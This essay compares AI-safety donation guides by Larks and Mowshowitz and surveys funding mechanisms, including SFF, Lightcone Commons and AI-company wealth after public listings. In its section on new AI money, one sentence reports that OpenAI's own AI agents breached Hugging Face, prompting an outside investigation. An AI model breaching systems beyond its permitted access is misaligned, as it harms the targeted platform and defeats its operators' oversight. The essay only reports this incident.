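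Confidential evidence is harder to allow for. Mowshowitz gave the Effective Institutions Project, which tries to improve important decisions about AI, a high confidence level partly because he confirmed that it had helped improve safety practices at a major AI company. The project asked him to keep the details private, though he points to Founders Pledge's public account of some of the project's work. He also had private reasons for thinking that FAI and CAIS are effective. His good access makes this testimony useful, but a donor who doubts his judgement can't check the private evidence.

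His conflicts of interest are at least visible, unlike many of Larks' in 2021. He lists his own nonprofit, Balsa Research, first, joking that he makes the rules, and his newsletter second, and he rates his confidence in both as high. He takes no pay from Balsa and does not intend to unless it receives much larger donations. SFF's Freedom Track recommended $33,000 for Balsa in 2024. Under the 2021 conflict rules he could not have funded it himself, but the published figures do not show who did. The post that replaced the guide in 2026 opened with Balsa's appeal for $650,000. Balsa receives about $100,000 in a typical year and received $280,000 in 2025.

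The tie to Lightcone matters more, because Lightcone is his top recommendation. He sits on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, once Lightcone's parent organisation, and has known everyone involved for a long time. It is some reassurance that other people also rate Lightcone highly. In 2025 SFF recommended $1,311,000 for it, including $1,245,000 from the Main Track and only $26,000 from the Freedom Track. However, at least one Main Track recommender, Malo Bourgon of MIRI, came from the same Berkeley community.

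Mowshowitz also omits, without comment, groups he considers a poor use of the marginal dollar and groups he thinks his honest opinion would not help. Organisations can ask him to remove them, and several have. He stresses that he may not have known about a missing group or had time to assess it. The policy is fair to the groups, but a donor already considering an unlisted charity learns almost nothing from its absence. Larks, by contrast, criticised groups by name.

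Using only the filters can mislead donors, because some labels do not match the comments beneath them. The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies how governments could pause AI development, is labelled medium confidence, but Mowshowitz wrote in its entry that he had lowered it to low. AI Lab Watch, which monitors AI companies' safety plans, is labelled high confidence and low funding needed, but its founder was not accepting donations.

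A reader of the 2025 guide objected to the "funding needed" label. A group with a $200,000 budget that will close next month without donations counts as "low", so someone skimming the list may assume that it does not need help. The objection is right, since the label measures how much money a group could use, not how soon it will run out. Larks' reserves ratio would have shown the urgency. A donor can find out how urgent the need is by asking the group about its runway.

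Readers of the 2024 guide disagreed about Orthogonal, a small group that looks for a mathematical route to safe AI. One agreed with the recommendation. Another had stopped following the group after deciding that it misunderstood basic ideas such as expected value, though that impression was more than a year old. A third replied that Orthogonal had since improved and that its unusual notation made its work hard for outsiders to follow. In 2025 Mowshowitz noted that his sources had become less enthusiastic and that the work was a long shot, but he kept his confidence level at high because he thinks the gamble is worthwhile.

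### The disagreement over policy

Mowshowitz says he is not very good at evaluating papers, so for Timaeus he relied partly on praise from researchers. In policy he looks for people who have used their connections to get something done before, and he thinks most think tanks are largely a waste of money. He can therefore assess groups that publish little, which Larks' method hardly allowed, but he has no direct measure of their effect either.

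They also differed on policy work. Larks feared that campaigns aimed at the public would turn AI researchers against safety rules. Mowshowitz sees the highest value in groups that push governments and AI companies towards better policies, including some that appeal to the public.

The difference is clearest with MIRI. Larks gave to it for its mathematics and stopped when it kept its research secret. MIRI has since dissolved the team that did much of its mathematical work, and it now mainly campaigns for an international agreement to halt AI progress, partly through the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Mowshowitz gives it a high confidence rating, though he sometimes disagrees with its approach, and he advises donating only if the donor shares its view of the problem. Enthusiasm for MIRI was far from general in 2025, when the Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000 for it and the Main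 Track recommended $46,000.

He also has high confidence in the AI Policy Institute, which polls the public about AI, and in Encode AI, a youth activist group. CLTR does the quiet advisory work that Larks admired, but Mowshowitz has low confidence in it, partly because he finds its requests too moderate. Mowshowitz also has low confidence in the LTFF, Larks' choice in 2021. He does not know whether its process favours insiders or projects that are easy to explain, and he doubts that its managers know.

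The disagreement may come partly from when each guide was written. Larks argued that useful rules would have to wait until leading AI researchers agreed they were needed. Since then, the heads of major AI companies and some of the most cited researchers have signed a CAIS statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This is some of the agreement Larks wanted, but the signatories may not support any particular law, and a public campaign could still provoke a backlash. A donor worried about a backlash could skip MIRI and Encode AI and consider IAPS, which works directly with officials and also has a high confidence rating from Mowshowitz.

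## How much money the guides moved, and whether small donors need them

No reliable figure exists for how much money either guide moved. Donors rarely report why they gave. A guide can also matter without prompting a gift, by changing a large funder's mind or by helping researchers find their way around the field.

### Gifts from readers

When asked whether donors had said that they benefited from the reviews or made specific decisions because of them, Larks replied that some had, sometimes years later, but generally without giving a figure. The reviews earned a lot of karma (points that forum users award to posts they like), but so did many posts that took far less effort, and Larks had few other ways to tell how many people the work was helping.

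Even a grateful donor may not know what difference a guide made. Suppose three people read Mowshowitz's guide and each give $5,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, his top pick. Anna would have given to Lightcone anyway, so the guide changed nothing. Ben would have given to MIRI, so the guide helped only if Lightcone makes better use of the money than MIRI would have. Carla would have kept her $5,000. All three can truthfully say they followed the guide, so it could be credited with $15,000, but only Carla's $5,000 is new money for the field.

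There is even less evidence of this kind for Mowshowitz's guides. The most suggestive sign is that his nonprofit, Balsa Research, received nearly three times its usual income in 2025. Readers of the guide may have contributed, but the total includes grants as well as donations, and Mowshowitz also helps Balsa raise money directly.

Mowshowitz has helped SFF distribute far larger sums, but he did so as an evaluator, not through the guides. He was describing that role when he gave thanks in *AI #196* (2026) for having "become trusted to distribute remarkably large amounts of money". In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he says he believes he earned that trust by trying to understand things and sharing what he learns. His writing may therefore have moved a lot of money indirectly, though more through years of newsletters than through his two posts about nonprofits.

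### Large funders and researchers as readers

Larks's highlight was learning that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had mentioned the reviews. Larks found out only long afterwards and knew of nothing that Suleyman did as a result. Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund told Larks that he really appreciated the reviews, offered to commission new ones, and was open to paying a bounty for the old ones. Chen helps other people give money away, so his opinion is some evidence that the reviews were useful to funders, though he didn't name a grant the reviews had changed.

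The reviews' use as a guide to the field is easier to document. In *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022), Thomas and Eli listed them among six earlier overviews. The 2023 "Shallow review" was also written with knowledge of them. But a citation is weak evidence of influence, and Thomas and Eli spent about 75 hours on their own overview because they thought no good source explained who was doing what and why. Larks had summarised each organisation's papers for the year, while Thomas and Eli wanted to know which problem each group was trying to solve and whether its plan could work.

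### Larks' case for stopping

In a note in August 2022, Larks gave reasons besides lack of time and conflicts of interest. Larks had written the reviews partly to stay involved in the community, and that involvement was no longer in doubt. Larks also thought small donors had less use for a guide now that large funders had so much more money, and named Open Philanthropy and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose Future Fund was making large grants at the time.

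Larks considered what a small donor could still do:

- Give to a large organisation that these funders support. Funging is then almost total, so the donor can probably pick any of them.
- Give to a large organisation that they have rejected. There is then a high chance that the donor is wrong.
- Give to a small organisation that they have not heard of. Larks probably could not help with that either.

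If a large funder responds to a gift by cutting its own grant to the group by nearly the same amount (almost total funging), the gift still has value, because the donor has in effect given to the funder. How good that is depends on whether the donor trusts the funder's judgement, but either way the donor gains nothing from carefully comparing groups the funder already supports.

One commenter asked whether a research assistant would make the reviews manageable for Larks, since there were so few in-depth investigations of the whole field. Another replied that large funders were now the readers who mattered, because a review could change how they saw an organisation. A third thought the reviews might be more valuable than ever because there were so many more funding decisions to inform, but added that Larks' time had probably become more valuable too.

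The arithmetic supports the commenters. A review that improves the use of 1% of a $10 million budget affects $100,000, as much as 20 readers giving $5,000 each. But a large funder's staff can interview researchers and read confidential plans. To improve their decisions, a review based mostly on public papers would have to include something they had missed, and there is no known case of Larks' reviews doing so.

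Events soon weakened the premise that the field was well funded. FTX collapsed in November 2022, less than three months after the note. In 2023 Asya Bergal, then chair of the LTFF, put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants the fund considered good enough to make. She expected the fund to depend more on individual donations. A small gift to the LTFF that year could have paid for work that was waiting for money, rather than simply replacing money from other funders.

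Large funders often disagree about which groups are good, whereas Larks' view of rejected organisations assumes that they mostly agree. In 2025, for example, SFF's own tracks disagreed widely about MIRI. So a donor who likes a group that one funder turned down isn't necessarily mistaken. It is still worth asking the group why, because the funder may have found a problem that outsiders can't see.

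Larks said only that a reviewer could not help with organisations that large funders have not heard of. That is compatible with Mowshowitz's advice to use local knowledge, because he thinks the donor may already know someone worth funding. *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* gives an example from Manifund, which gives individuals budgets to grant as they see fit. One of them paid for five weeks of Robert Long's time so that he could research AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and evaluated the welfare of the AI model Claude Opus 4. In July 2023, two other people with Manifund budgets gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of neural networks, and $25,000 to the researcher Joseph Bloom.

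These grants were about the size that an individual donor could afford. But the post makes the case for regranting, so it features successes, and readers can't tell from those how often such grants fail. A donor also couldn't have found Long through an annual guide, which would have come out too late to help a researcher who was deciding whether to look for a job.

Larks' list leaves out groups that large funders know and like but cannot fully fund. There were many of these in 2026. After that year's SFF round, Mowshowitz wrote that he would have been happy for his choices to receive vastly more money than the round had available. A guide is most useful to small donors in such cases, because it can list good groups that still have room for more funding.

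### Lightcone Commons

In the summer of 2026, Mowshowitz still planned to publish a third edition soon. On 1 December, he instead published a post with Balsa's fundraising letter and an update on his other philanthropic work. He promised that the update would include some top options for donors, with a focus on a new platform, Lightcone Commons.

Mowshowitz's work for SFF helps explain why he had no time for a full guide. More than 200 applications remained in the 2026 round after SFF filtered out those without an initial endorsement. Recommenders are supposed to spend about 30 hours on a round, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz sometimes spent several times that long on an application and still felt he had too little time. He thought nobody could keep so many applications in their head and the process was clearly breaking down.

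Lightcone Commons is partly an attempt to fix this. Lightcone Infrastructure runs it, using a version of SFF's process in which evaluators can ignore applications outside their areas of expertise. Oliver Habryka, Lightcone Infrastructure's chief executive, announced in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) that Mowshowitz would be an evaluator in the first round, and Mowshowitz confirmed it. Habryka expected funders to give $15 million to $25 million in that round. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose money supports Coefficient Giving, planned to contribute about $5 million.

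Each evaluator ranks projects in the order they would fund them and decides how much to give each one before moving to the next. Funders can make their own list, or delegate some or all of their money to evaluators whose judgement they trust. Habryka suggests that a funder who doesn't already trust an evaluator should spend about ten hours reading the evaluators' work and watching their debates. Someone who wants to choose projects directly should allow about 50 hours.

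Funders pay 2% to the evaluator and 3% to the platform on top of the grants they make through that evaluator. If they send $1 million in grants through Mowshowitz at the standard rates, they pay $1.05 million in total, including $20,000 to him and $30,000 to the platform.

When several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. If one funder is giving $1 million and another $3 million, and both want a project to receive $200,000, the smaller funder pays $50,000 and the larger pays $150,000. If the smaller funder thinks the project should get only $100,000, they split that first $100,000 in the same proportion, as $25,000 and $75,000. The larger funder pays the other $100,000 alone, for a total of $175,000.

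This turns funging into an agreed rule. Without the smaller funder, the larger one would have paid the full $200,000, so in the first case the smaller funder's contribution frees $50,000 for the larger funder's next choice. Lightcone Commons points out that charitable funders normally have a reason to wait for someone else to pay for a project they all like. The platform gives them less reason to wait because everyone can see the split before committing any money.

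A donor with $5,000 cannot easily use the platform, which is for people who give away at least $100,000 a year. Habryka wants new funders to have a substantial chance of distributing at least $50,000 in the coming round. The LTFF planned to put in about $2 million, so a small donor could give to the LTFF and hope that some of the money goes through the platform, but would then be relying on the LTFF's managers, in whom Mowshowitz had low confidence.

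The platform doesn't replace a public guide either. Funders can read every application and almost every evaluation before they commit, but the public can't. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* says that funders choose whether to publish their grants and evaluators choose whether to publish their rankings. The first round is over, and Lightcone Commons has published a report on what the round funded. Small donors can use the report as a more recent list of candidates than the 2025 guide, but a group that has just received a large grant may need a $5,000 donation less than one that narrowly missed out.

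Mowshowitz has a conflict of interest in recommending the platform. Lightcone Infrastructure was already his top pick among nonprofits, and he now earns more when funders send money through him. He disclosed the fee when he introduced the platform. Other evaluators also have ties. Nate Soares is president of MIRI, and Caleb Parikh runs the LTFF, which evaluates many of the same groups. Funders can take this into account by reading the evaluations, but small donors have much less information.

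In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) worries that the field is returning to the freewheeling grantmaking of 2022. He had heard that groups of friends began performing for the people who controlled FTX's money. He wants stricter reporting of conflicts of interest and would welcome journalists investigating Lightcone Commons, SFF and Coefficient Giving. Chen replied that the major mistakes of that period were failures to fund good things. The field needs more outsiders who judge organisations in public, as Larks did, if Young is right. If Chen is right, it needs more people who can find good projects quickly, which Lightcone Commons is better suited to than an annual review.

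### New money from AI companies

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026) set out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* how much of this its owners may give to charity.

| Source | Estimated value | Share price used | When charities might receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | $87.64 | No timetable announced |
| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion | $95 | Many employees cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
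| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $53 billion | $95 | Depends on the employees' gifts |
| Pledges by the seven co-founders | $112 billion | $83 | Undecided; they may be unable to sell for up to a year, and the pledges are revocable |

Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that charities working on everything from global health to animal welfare are hoping for a share. But even a small fraction would change the field. One percent of the shares employees have pledged would be worth $230 million, nearly seven times SFF's whole 2025 round and equal to 46,000 gifts of $5,000.

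On those figures, small donors need a guide less. Larks' argument about funging gets stronger as more organisations gain a wealthy backer, and choosing carefully between two well-funded groups makes little difference. Most of the new donors are also rich enough to use Lightcone Commons. About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its donation programme, so the average pledge may exceed $8 million, though the amounts probably vary enormously.

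The case for guides is that these donors are new to giving, busy, and mostly experts in something else. Mowshowitz expects that by default they will give to safe, easily understood choices or cautious regranting organisations, miss small and unusual opportunities, fall for people who are good at extracting money, or give nothing for years. Coefficient Giving also sees a shortage of people who can spend large sums well. In its *Request for Proposals* (2026), it plans to support at least 13 new or growing funds, though only in global health and wellbeing.

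Mowshowitz also thinks wise new donors will worry about how their friendships and conversations will change once people know they have money to give. A public guide suits these donors because they can read it without telling anyone. It would also help employees who want to check an adviser's suggestions before handing over control of their money.

Public guides are also useful because the new money comes from the companies that safety groups are supposed to scrutinise. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, to investigate after OpenAI's own AI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*,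 argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how much those companies are worth. Small donors could not easily replace Redwood's grant, which equals 7,200 gifts of $5,000. But they could keep a smaller watchdog going, and a guide by someone with no stake in an AI company could help them find one.

The money could also lose much of its value. Between the Thursday and the Monday after the listing, the estimated value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the match fell from $156 billion to $144 billion. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks how likely AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted reported that Claude's estimate was 10%, and said their own guess would be higher, if anything. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily invested in AI, so a crash could hit the field's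 old and new funders together. Small donors would then matter more, as they did after FTX collapsed. Another commenter thought such a loss might be acceptable because funding would be worth much less in that world.

The delay before employees can sell is probably the most useful fact for a donor with $5,000 in December 2026. A group that will run out of money in February cannot wait for gifts that may arrive in the spring or later. Large funders may step in early, so the donor may want to check who already supports the group in Manifund's *Trace*, a public database of AI safety grants. The donor may also want to ask the group what it will do if no more money arrives before the summer.
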